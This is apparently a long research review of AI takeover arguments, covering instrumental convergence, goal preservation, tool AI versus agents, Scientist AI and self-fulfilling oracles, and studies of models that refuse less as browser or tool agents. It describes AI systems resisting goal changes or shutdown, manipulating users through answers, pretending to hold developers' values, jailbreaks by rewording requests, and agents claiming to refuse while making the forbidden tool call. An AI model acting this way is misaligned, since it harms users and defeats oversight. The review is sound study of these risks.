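Proponents usually fill the gap by arguing that training will give systems the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that these errors come in degrees. A system that values green tea slightly too much, for example, is misaligned but harmless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it and explained why it would be wrong.

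One conversation is weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent after long training on results. But it shows that the model recognises the plan as wrong, so the disaster is no longer likely to come from misunderstanding the instruction. Anyone who expects a catastrophe now has to explain why a system that understands what people want would pursue something very different on a large scale.

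### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that Sia's goals are random, and finds that little follows from this.

Gallow first distinguishes what would be valuable for Sia to have from what it would be rational for her to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people, but most don't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to improve her own mind or take over a power station would make you wait longer. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a related gap in Bostrom's version of the argument, which needs an account of what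 it means to "promote" a goal.

In Gallow's model, Sia's desire for each possible world is a random quantity with the same average, equally likely to be above or below it, and unrelated to her desires for other worlds. Sia may also care about how an outcome comes about. In any single choice between two acts, she is then as likely to prefer one as the other. She is no more likely to prefer an act that could lead to nine outcomes than an act that leads to one, because chance picks the outcome, whereas the agent in the worked example could choose among the nine.

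Gallow nevertheless finds three biases:

- *Certainty.* Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act could have many results, the good ones and bad ones tend to average out, so it is less often the best option.
- *Keeping her desires.* Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and that changing her desires now would make her choose a. If she keeps them, she will get whichever she prefers. She is therefore comparing one random value with the better of two. If all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
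- *More choices later.* Each day Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. Today's prize has to beat all the later ones, so she will probably wait.

The last two follow from the same kind of counting as the formula n / (n + 1). Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues on more of the mathematics than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether having more choices later amounts to survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. A preference for more possible choices makes her likely to pull the trigger. Killing off humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since people's decisions keep creating new ones.

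Gallow adds that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to say 500,000,000. Gallow concludes that random desires give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

That conclusion seems right for truly random desires. Some critics object that Gallow's model treats Sia's desires for two nearly identical worlds as unrelated, though an agent with any ordinary goal would value them about equally. In an online reply, Gallow defends the distribution as the most natural one. He also asks critics which distribution they would use to show that power-seeking is likely. *The Veto Variable* builds on instrumental convergence but concedes that the size of these biases is an open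 question.

The roulette game is a weaker objection to the argument than it seems, because few real agents get more choices by risking destruction. Shutdown usually ends all of an office agent's choices, so a bias towards more choices would in practice favour staying on. But this reply depends on which decisions agents typically face, and Gallow says there is no obvious way to assign probabilities to those decisions.

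### The timing problem for goal preservation

Goal preservation is the aim on Bostrom's list that most directly threatens people's ability to correct an AI system. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and works towards making them on Monday, then abandons the goal on Tuesday. From Tuesday onwards it makes no paperclips, but it no longer wants any, so it never fails to do what the goal requires while it has the goal.

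One reply is that Monday's agent can act to affect what happens on Tuesday. If an engineer asks for access to its settings, the agent can predict that granting access will mean fewer paperclips, and it still wants paperclips. An agent that ranks its present actions by their predicted results therefore has a reason to refuse. Agents in Gallow's model rank actions this way, which is why they favour keeping their desires. So the timing problem seems to be a stronger objection to a general rule of rationality than to a prediction about this kind of planner. It is an open question whether future systems will plan this way.

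If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the practical effect could still be large. An agent that didn't resist having its goal changed would let people repair mistakes after deployment. But it might resist being switched off or losing its computers, since both would interfere with whatever goal it had at the time.

### Goals with limits

Most tasks end, and an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk needs to survive for just a few minutes and has almost no use for a data centre. It may have a slight reason to avoid shutdown on the way to the shop, but it has nothing to do afterwards, so it has little reason to defend itself against someone who is prepared to wait. Drexler's translator is similar, because its task ends when the text is translated. In the worked example, n would include only the final states that the agent cares about and can reach before its deadline. Giving agents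 limited goals would therefore greatly weaken the argument while keeping the agents useful.

It can be hard to state exactly the limit we intend. An agent that must deliver the milk before the kitchen clock shows noon could succeed by stopping the clock. People also want help with tasks that take years, such as running a company, and an agent that ignored effects beyond this afternoon would do those tasks badly.

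Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives a further reason for doubt. He argues that the goals a system learns may grow in scale when it has larger opportunities. Nobody will directly train a system to care about the whole world over centuries, because developers can train systems only on tasks much smaller and shorter than those they eventually want done. But humans evolved in small groups, with no selection for caring about events on other continents or in later centuries, and some people still devote their lives to such concerns. Similarly, a system that had always earned rewards by collecting resources in a simulation might want as many resources as possible.

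This analogy is not proof, and many human goals don't extend far into the future. Most people care far more about their families than about the next millennium. We therefore can't assume that short training tasks will produce short-term goals, or that they will produce long-term ones.

### How goal-directed an agent has to be

The argument needs more than a system that we can describe as having a goal. Ngo lists six traits that together make an agent goal-directed in the sense that matters:

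- *Self-awareness.* The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A very good model of physics might have no place in it for the computer that runs it.
- *Planning.* It considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only different ways to split a question into parts.
- *Consequentialism.* It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. People often follow rules instead.
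- *Scale.* Effects that are far away or far in the future influence its choices.
- *Coherence.* It works as a unit towards the plan it judges best, whereas people often have desires that conflict.
- *Flexibility.* It changes its plans as circumstances change, instead of repeating a routine that no longer makes sense.

Each of the six traits is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none, while a satellite navigation device has a little consequentialism because it sends drivers around traffic jams. The convergence argument weakens if any trait is missing. For example, a system without self-awareness may not represent its own off switch, and one without scale has little use for large resources. Even a system with all six might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

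Ngo argues that these traits do not appear automatically as systems become more intelligent, and that training has to favour them. People associate understanding the world with changing it because evolution selected our ancestors for both, but a system trained mainly to answer questions might never develop much agency. Training in complex, open-ended environments favours agency, particularly when agents compete, because those that plan further ahead and adapt better will do better. Since developers have shifted towards outcome-based training on long tasks, Ngo's argument gives more cause for concern about today's agents than about a model that has only learned to predict text.

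Several of the traits also depend partly on intelligence. A system that understands more can recognise its own position, consider longer plans and find another route when one fails. Matteucci and colleagues worry that capability and Property X could reinforce each other. A system that seeks power gains resources and abilities, and a more capable system understands cause and effect better, which helps it see how to gain more. They compare capability to the electricity a country generates, and Property X to the carbon its power stations emit. A country can have plenty of electricity without dangerous emissions if it chooses its power stations well, and they think systems with little of Property X could likewise provide most of the benefits of advanced AI.

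Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that ordinary useful systems would be goal-directed enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent that always maximises a single measure of value has a reason to control almost everything, because almost anything might help a little. This can create conflict even between goals that look compatible. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they would still conflict if they both needed the same energy. But a system can tend to bring about a result without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems "pseudo-agents".

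Grace gives the example of a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. With enough rules it could keep a house tidy, but it would not look for new ways to make houses tidier, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. A more sophisticated system might make strategic plans for Walmart and forecast its sales without ever trying to manipulate everyone's brains, because it did not learn to behave that way.

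Grace also questions whether companies would want the most single-minded agents. If maximisers tend to cause terrible side effects when their instructions are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller, more frequent problems for their owners. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Companies might therefore settle on systems that pursue goals only moderately well. Grace accepts that this could still be more agency than is good for society, since companies don't pay for all the harm they do to others.

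Even a strongly goal-directed system might have acceptable goals. Some writers have argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single element such as boredom could make the future worthless. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. A system that learns from many examples tends to be slightly wrong in many places, and slight differences in values might be no worse than the differences between people. Grace recognises that the comparison works less well if a system understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want, in which case its real goals could be almost anything.

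*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly questions whether an AI system would have one overriding goal. Convergence scenarios tend to involve a single optimiser whose final goal determines everything else it does. A language model instead picks its words partly at random from plausible continuations, influenced by the whole conversation. This is an accurate description of text generation, but it does not rule out persistence. A coding agent picks its words the same way, and it can still keep rewriting a program until the tests pass.

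Much of Grace's case depends on quantities that nobody had measured in 2022. One is how strongly training, competition and the demand for useful work push systems towards goal-directedness. Another is how goal-directed a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Grace objects that the usual argument shows that there is pressure towards goal-directedness, but not that the pressure is strong enough to make systems dangerous.

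## Whether a superintelligent system without goals would be safe

Grace questions how goal-directed useful systems would be. A stricter test of the argument from planning is to imagine a system that has no goals but whose intelligence can grow without limit. Criminals could still misuse it, and people could still come to depend on it too much. The dispute is over whether it would also endanger careful users who only want good answers.

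### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that any very intelligent machine would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints this part of the critique, contrasts two kinds of program:

- A *tool* calculates which action would best achieve a given aim, using the data it already has. It then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.
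- An *agent* makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

Google Maps has no reason to trick a driver, because nothing in the program depends on whether the driver takes its route. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost any software. If so, they could keep improving the calculation without making the program more of an agent.

Karnofsky also thought that a tool could do much of what seems to require an agent. A tool that needs more data can recommend an experiment and explain why. A tool that can improve its own design can stop after a fixed number of rounds, leaving a better tool. Someone might still build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but Karnofsky expected such a person to ignore safety advice, so he thought the remedy was better security.

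Karnofsky thought that earlier writers on oracles had something different in mind. He read a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom as describing an "agent trapped in a box", which has goals of its own and which people hope to contain. A boxed agent only answers questions, but it has reasons to choose its answers for their effects. Gwern suggests that it might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. People would then depend on the box to contain a superintelligent opponent. A tool without goals would not need a box, if someone could build such a tool.

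Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but very hard to program. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts its outcome and reports the best action. No computer could do this for a hard problem. Even with the Rubik's Cube, researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. A planner that could match those researchers would have to do original computer science.

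Explaining the result is difficult too. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of positions, and nobody can check by hand that a proposed DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Developers might therefore make the tool look for explanations that people find helpful. But choosing an explanation for its effect on the reader is a kind of action. In one example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that the patient will die soon whatever they do. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which meets the request because it ends the disease at no cost.

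The safety of such a tool depends largely on what its score measures. Suppose plan A would achieve 100 points if people carried it out, but they have only a 10% chance of accepting it. Plan B would achieve 60 points and has a 90% chance of acceptance. A tool that scores plans by what would happen if people carried them out ranks A first. A tool that scores them by what will happen once people have read its report gives A 10 points and B 54. But if describing A misleadingly would raise its chance of acceptance to 90%, this second tool could get 90 points by doing so. Karnofsky had the first kind of tool in mind. Yudkowsky worried that efforts to make it useful would turn it into the second, manipulative kind.

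### Plans that are dangerous whoever carries them out

Even a tool without goals can produce dangerous plans. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. An agent might kill everyone, since the dead do not suffer. A tool would instead list plans, and people could choose "cure all diseases". But most of the plans might be ways to kill or lobotomise people, and they would not be labelled so clearly. An efficient plan would be a long series of steps, such as funding a laboratory, running a program and emailing a politician, and people would have to judge it from the tool's summary. They could not train the tool to summarise such plans better by comparing examples, because they would not know what the plans did.

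The search also favours plans that people will not stop. A plan that began with killing Abdul and then Beatrice would score low, because people would soon abandon it and it would achieve little. A plan scores well if people are content to continue until it has worked, or until it is too late to stop. This is true even if the tool ignores how people will react to its list, because success after the first step still depends on them. Armstrong adds that the tool is itself an available resource. The highest-scoring plans would probably have people consult it again or turn it into an agent.

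On this view, separating calculation from action does not remove the danger, because the danger comes from how the search selects a plan. Suppose that one possible plan in a million outscores every acceptable plan and does serious harm that is not apparent from its summary. A program that examines 1,000 plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A program that examines ten million has a better than 99.99% chance, and it will put the plan at the top of its list. Examining more plans raises the risk without giving the program any more goals. In the earlier formula, α, the risk that intelligence adds without any agency in the machine, would therefore be positive even when nobody intends harm.

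The argument assumes that the score leaves out something people care about, and that people follow the plan without noticing the problem. One commenter under Armstrong's post objected that Karnofsky was thinking of a transparent tool, whose reasoning people could inspect with the help of less powerful AI systems. Another suggested an oracle for pure mathematics, which would receive only axioms and a statement to prove, and would return to its original state after each problem. It could not manipulate people because it would know nothing about them. A third commenter pointed out that it would become useful for engineering only when someone gave it knowledge of physics, and that it could become very dangerous once it knew a lot about humans. Keeping a system ignorant of the world also limits its intelligence, if intelligence includes modelling the world.

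### How Scientist AI would work

A system that only estimates probabilities avoids part of this problem because it does not search for plans. If an engineer asks how likely a bridge is to collapse, the evidence determines which number is right. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design more exactly. Suppose that a hospital wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver:

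1. *Labelling the data.* Software rewrites the sources so that facts and claims look different. Blood tests go in as facts. The manufacturer's assurance goes in as "the company stated in May that the drug is safe", which is true whether or not the drug is safe.
2. *Weighing theories.* Before the data come in, let the theory that the drug is harmful have probability 0.2, and the theory that it is nearly harmless 0.8. The blood test results had a probability of 0.6 if the drug is harmful and 0.1 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the drug is harmful rises to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6. The company's statement changes nothing if the company would have made it either way.
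3. *Answering the question.* If a new patient has a 30% chance of liver damage under the first theory and a 2% chance under the second, the answer is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.188, or about 19%.

In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate the result. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and uses these estimates in its answer. Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the statement that the claim is true. The network therefore has to estimate whether the claim about the drug is true, as well as what people say about it. An ordinary language model learns to write what the company would probably write next, and Bengio and colleagues worry that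 such imitation also teaches it human drives such as self-preservation.

Training rewards the Predictor only for coming close to the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports, so what happens after people use its answers does not affect its score. Developers are not allowed to choose between two saved versions by comparing their effects after release, although they can add later observations to the data for the next training run. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions. It can still learn to predict what would happen if the hospital withdrew the drug, because the data support an answer, but training never rewards it for making one outcome happen instead of another.

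Bengio and colleagues call this training consequence-invariant and define it mathematically. If two futures that are equally likely given the past are swapped, training must treat the correspondingly swapped Predictor in the same way. For example, if a counter moves left or right at random and forecasts influence its direction, a Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer the counter towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero in place. The symmetry therefore blocks only some kinds of steering. The design also requires it only of the training process, since a half-trained Predictor makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly violate it.

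Finally, ordinary software acts as a guardrail. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if an answer is released and if no answer is released. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a set limit or more. For example, raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. The same check could apply to other systems. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggests using Scientist AIs as monitors that reject dangerous inputs to untrusted agents and dangerous outputs from them.

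### What the safety theorem proves

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. It might, for instance, give accurate answers to almost everything but consistently underestimate the risk of one particular disaster. The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts a limit on the probability of this. People first choose a harm to guard against. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with releasing no answers at all. Then, at every stage of training,

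P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Both quantities come from sorting possible Predictors into bands with similar error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

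Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments per user, and 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

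The errors of a real network would probably be far from independent. If a Predictor wrongly learned that flattery is harmless, that misconception could produce most of the 10,000 errors. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the estimate of rarity can collapse if the dangerous errors lie in directions that training hardly penalises and that many Predictors share. The argument for a small C is that no part of the training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would have to come from an accidental correlation. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar errors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

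The theorem follows from a few lines of algebra once C has a limit. To conclude that a real system is safe, its developers would need several further assumptions:

- The labelling software reliably separates claims from facts. The paper states what this software must do but does not provide it.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities in order to steer the answers.
- The probabilities that the data support are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. If the data contain no hint of a danger, even a perfect Predictor will miss it.
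- Answers that each pass the guardrail do not add up to a large risk.

The guarantee also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build around the Predictor, or interacting Predictors. It applies to harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it does not cover harm from a correct answer that reveals how to make a new disease or a correct proof that breaks an encryption scheme.

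The paper contains no experiments, and developers could not simply convert an existing language model into the Predictor. But with more computation, the Predictor should come closer to a unique correct set of probabilities, making it more accurate and less likely to hide a danger. If the assumptions hold, greater intelligence would therefore reduce the risk of losing control to the Predictor itself, contrary to the usual expectation.

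### Forecasts that make themselves true

A question can have more than one accurate answer if the answer affects the outcome. Suppose that depositors read an oracle's forecast of the probability that their bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, they leave their money in the bank, which then fails with probability 5%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their savings and the bank fails with probability 99%. A forecast is accurate if it equals the probability of failure after it is announced, so 5% and 99% are both accurate, and the oracle could ruin the bank by announcing 99%.

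Training on real outcomes would make this worse. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is common, an accurate forecast of probability p has an average penalty of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), or about 0.20 for a forecast of 5% and 0.06 for a forecast of 99%. A bank in a panic is easier to predict, so an oracle that learned from what happened after its forecasts would score better by announcing the collapse, even if it had no prior wish to harm banks.

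Scientist AI's training removes this incentive, but someone or something must still decide which number to publish. In the 2026 design, the Predictor answers a separate question about each possible announcement, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the oracle announces 5%. Each question has only one right answer. The scaffolding then chooses among the announcements that would prove accurate, using a rule that people wrote and can audit. The rule might favour the announcement with the least predicted harm, which here is 5%. That is surely better for the depositors, but it also means that the system as a whole has chosen a forecast for its effects. This is a small amount of agency, though in a part of the system that people can inspect.

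The 2025 proposal from Bengio and colleagues includes a different remedy, in which people could ask a counterfactual question about a world where the AI does not exist or cannot influence anything. An election forecast would then estimate how people would vote if they never saw it. For the bank, suppose rumours are already circulating and it would fail with probability 60% without a forecast. The counterfactual question has a single answer, 60%, so the oracle has no choice to exploit. But when depositors read "60%", they panic and the true probability rises to 99%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because anyone who asks one will read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world.

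Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities. For the bank, the calculation starts with 60%, the probability if the oracle gives no answer. If depositors acted on 60%, the probability would become 99%, so 99% joins the set. If they acted on 99%, or on both numbers together, the probability would again be 99%, so the set is complete and the oracle reports {60%, 99%}. The report is self-consistent because whichever part of it people act on, the resulting probability is in the set. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists and that it reduces to the ordinary forecast when announcements have no influence. The rule fixes the set in advance, so the oracle can't choose what to report.

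The rule can still miss possibilities that matter. A prediction of 5% for the bank would be just as self-fulfilling, but the set omits it because a calculation that starts from 60% never reaches it. Heitzig finds the same problem in an example about a start-up, where announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success would make that chance correct. Starting from 40%, the smallest set includes 10% but not the more optimistic 80% or 90%. A more even-handed version of the rule includes all three, but in this example it gives the whole range from 10% to 90%, which is much less informative for the founder. People would have to decide in advance which version to use.

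Reporting the set "60% or 99%" would not save the bank either, since depositors who read it would still withdraw their money. Heitzig accepts this, because people consult oracles to act on the answers. The proposal prevents the oracle from using its influence selectively, but somebody else still has to decide whether to publish the report.

### Whether acting on the answers creates an agent

When Bengio and colleagues presented the 2025 proposal on a forum, one critic welcomed the direction but thought they distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. As with the chess classifier, the same outputs can be labels or moves depending on how people use them. The critic also argued that a powerful predictor would form hypotheses about itself, and that consistent errors in its world model could act much like persistent goals. Several world models might fit all the data, which would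 give a superintelligent system some freedom over its answers that people could not monitor. A system that learns to predict deceptive agents might also draw an analogy with its own situation and start to deceive.

The person who replied made a separate case for the proposal instead of defending the paper's own arguments. On this account, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, and the tighter the feedback between the system and the world. It also matters how much of the world lies between the system's outputs and the outcomes that count. Training set-ups therefore form a spectrum:

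| Training | What the score depends on | Time span and contact with the world |
|---|---|---|
| A system that runs a company | The stock price | Years, with many actions and observations each second |
| Reinforcement learning for current language models | The results of tasks | Shorter, with looser ties to the outside world |
| Training a predictor | The outputs themselves, whatever they cause | Little feedback across time |

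A competent system from the first row would almost certainly be a powerful agent, because training selected it for its ability to push the world into a particular state. A system from the last row could also become an agent, either by accident or because developers trained a predictor to copy an agent's outputs, but this seems much less likely. The critic agreed that the proposals probably reduce agency.

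A third participant pointed out that if developers need a system that can cure cancer, training without outcomes may take much more computation to reach that level of ability. The extra computation might bring back some agency, so comparing the rows at equal computation could be misleading. Nobody in the exchange knew how large this effect would be, and the participant thought finding out might take experiments.

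The sharpest disagreement was about people who act on an oracle's advice. One commenter claimed that an oracle is an agent if anyone plans to follow its advice. The critic claimed more moderately that people could easily create an agent by accident once the oracle's answers regularly affected the world, even without feedback. The reply to the stronger claim was that a powerful agent's outputs are dangerous because it selects them to cause an outcome even when people try to prevent it, whereas an oracle's answers depend on a standard such as truth. If a government announced that it would do the opposite of whatever the system recommended, an agent with the goal of getting a dam built would recommend against the dam. An oracle that predicted the dam would reduce flooding would give the same answer as before.

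This useful distinction explains why following good advice does not turn the adviser into an agent. But the plans themselves can still be dangerous. One participant imagined asking an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installing whatever it wrote. If the user asks which code would make the robot most likely to succeed, a truthful answer is code that succeeds even when people get in its way. The oracle has not chosen its answer to influence the user, but the user has asked for something that can overcome resistance. The safety of an honest oracle therefore depends heavily on what people ask, including whether they ask what else the code would do.

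People could also create an agent on purpose. The person defending the proposal accepted that scaffolding around an oracle could in principle produce an agent as dangerous as one trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues also admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, such as building a new weapon, and feeding back the results. To prevent this, they would rely on guardrails, secure access and the law. The 2026 guarantee does not cover such an agent, even if the Predictor inside it is perfectly honest. A more accurate Predictor would make the agent more effective.

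## What happens when the same model is given more agency

Building an agent around a model makes the model more effective, but it need not make the model behave any worse. Researchers can test this by keeping the model the same and adding tools, training on agents' tasks, or other agents to work with. The number of harmful acts to expect from a system is roughly

H = N × p × s,

where N is the number of opportunities it has to do harm, p is its propensity to take them, and s is the chance that it succeeds when it tries. Suppose an office agent gets 1,000 chances a year to evade a company rule, takes 2% of them and succeeds half the time. H is then 10. Tools mostly raise N, since a chatbot without an email account can't send a threatening email. Practice with the tools raises s, the system's effective capability. Only a higher p means that the model has become more willing to do harm, and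 many experiments on agents measure p and s together.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using conversations. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested whether models still refuse when they control a web browser. They wrote 100 harmful browser tasks and matched each to a chat request. In one pair, the chatbot is asked to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser agent to send one to a particular address. Most of the tasks ran on imitation websites.

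OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests to get past its refusals, the agent attempted 98 of the 100. Adding a long web page before the chat request did not produce a comparable increase, so the length of an agent's input does not explain the difference. Other models were more cautious as agents, and the rates without rewording ranged from 10% to 74% across the eight models that Kumar and colleagues tested.

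Later experiments found similar gaps. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a web agent that make it easier to misuse. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), their model refused every malicious task when tested alone, but the agent built on it failed to refuse 46.6% of them. The survey also describes an experiment in which attempts to get malicious code out of a model succeeded 1.6 times as often, on average, when the model was put inside a coding agent.

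A web agent differs from a chatbot in many ways at once. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated some of them by adding one at a time. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test that pairs each request with imitation tools for carrying it out, and gave the same requests to eight models whose weights are public. The table shows how often three of the models refused:

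| What the model receives with the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to reply in words | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| General instructions for an agent, but no tools | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Tools, with an instruction to reply in words | 55% | 81% | 87% |
| Tools, with an instruction to use them | 10% | 30% | 78% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for a reply in words. Telling them to act reduced refusals further, and the total fall ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

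The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell the two apart from the network's internal activity with or without tools. But with tools, it took a stronger internal signal of harm to produce a refusal. This is a change in propensity, because the model was less likely to refuse a request it classed as equally harmful. Part of the fall in refusals may come from the scoring, since another AI model judged the replies in the conditions without tools, while the researchers looked for relevant tool calls in the others. But refusals also fell between the last two rows, which use the same scoring.

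*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) compared chat with tool use in finance, healthcare, education and law. The researchers' software counted a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected patient data or claimed to skip a required approval. For the harmful requests that each of five models had refused in chat, they measured how often the same model made an unsafe call when given a matching request with tools. The rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3 14B.

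This measure can only show models getting worse, because it leaves out every request that a model accepted in chat but did not act on when it had tools. Across all the harmful requests, Qwen3 failed to refuse about 25% in chat and made unsafe tool calls for 54%. Command R failed to refuse 33% in chat but made unsafe calls for 11%, and two of the other models showed the same pattern. The comparison is rough, because a model that makes no tool call may still give harmful advice in words. Even so, the results do not support the claim that tools make every model more dangerous overall.

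Command R's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model used tools for only 40% of harmless requests and so often failed to act whether or not acting was safe. Every tool call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe. If its tool use improved and nothing else changed, it would probably make more unsafe calls.

Instructions also affect a model's propensity to act unsafely. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

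*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models and found a related problem. In some cases, a model refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. One told the user that it had to follow data protection rules while it was requesting and exporting clinical data. Even with safety reminders, the six models produced 219 such cases. The words and the action came from the same run, so the test does not compare a chatbot with an agent. It does show that people can't rely on an agent's refusal without checking what the agent did.

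Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the models with software that blocked forbidden calls. All six models leaked less private information but attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the software had reduced their opportunities without changing their propensity.

In all these experiments a person asks for the harm, so they provide evidence about misuse but little about whether agents pursue harmful aims of their own. The gap may also come from how developers train refusals. A model trained to refuse mainly in conversation may not have learned to refuse when the next step is a tool call, and more training with tools might close much of the gap.

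### Training a model to act

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, gave models extra training on examples of harmless agent tasks, such as finding something on a website. They then tested the models on both harmless and harmful tasks. These are the results for web tasks before and after the training:

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
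|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

Hahm and colleagues conclude that training on agent tasks makes models more likely to carry out harmful instructions and less likely to refuse them. On web tasks, however, only Llama refused less often after the training. Qwen refused more often but still completed four times as many harmful tasks, because it had become more competent. It completed about 65% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, up from about 15% before the training.

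After the training, Llama refused fewer harmful tasks and succeeded more often at those it attempted. The share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 24% to 62%. The drop in refusals alone would have raised it to about 32%, and the rest of the increase came from the higher success rate.

The code tests are better evidence of a change in propensity, because refusals fell for all five models that Hahm and colleagues trained on code. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 20% of harmful coding tasks before the training and 3% after, although GPT-4o mini's refusals only fell from 40% to 37%.

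The trained models could still refuse. When the researchers made Llama begin every reply with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%. They then used an automatic search to find opening words that raised refusals on web tasks by an average of 68% and reduced performance on harmless tasks by less than 2%.

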